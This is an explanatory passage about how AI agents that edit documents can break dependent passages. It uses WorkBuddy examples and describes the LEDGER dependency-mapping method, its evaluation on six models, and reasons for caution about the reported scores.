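Changing only the passage that the user or critic mentions is safe only if nothing else depends on it. In another WorkBuddy task, the agent had to change a rule so that a flight counted as delayed if it was at least 15 minutes late. Updating the rule made the summary and the timeline wrong, because both still described a flight that was exactly 15 minutes late as on time.

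In another task, the agent had to set a payment deadline of 30 days after acceptance. It inserted the new deadline but deleted the condition that the supplier must first provide a valid invoice. In the flight report, by contrast, the agent had changed too little.

Dependencies are harder to find in prose than in a spreadsheet, where formulas name the cells they use. *LEDGER* (Wang, Garg and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a revised figure caption. A distant paragraph may mention "the linear scaling shown in the figure" without giving the figure's number. If the new caption no longer describes linear scaling, that paragraph needs to change too, but a search for the figure number would not find it.

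Their system maps these connections before editing:

1. It divides the document into units, such as paragraphs, figures and tables.
2. A model identifies explicit references between units and cases where one unit makes sense only with information from another. The system also links units on similar topics.
3. For each edit, the system retrieves the target passage, what it relies on and what relies on it. If there is too much text, explicit references take priority.
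4. After the edit, it checks for broken references, inconsistent terms and passages that no longer fit together, then updates the map.

Wang and colleagues tested this method on six models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The models' average consistency score was 76.5%, up from 56.6% with a comparison method in which the model could read the whole document but changed only the targeted section. Some of the gain may therefore come from being able to correct other sections, not from the map.

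The exact scores call for caution. The overall pass rate, which should require success on every measure, was 78.1% with the map. This is higher than the consistency score, so that score can't just be the share of edits that passed the consistency check. The comparison method included the whole document but used only about 1,800 tokens per edit on average, so most of the documents must have been short. The averages are therefore weak evidence about long reports.

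The map shows the agent what might have to change, but the agent needs the user's instructions to know what it may change. In the electricity example, the agent must leave the source records alone even though they are closely connected to the corrected total.
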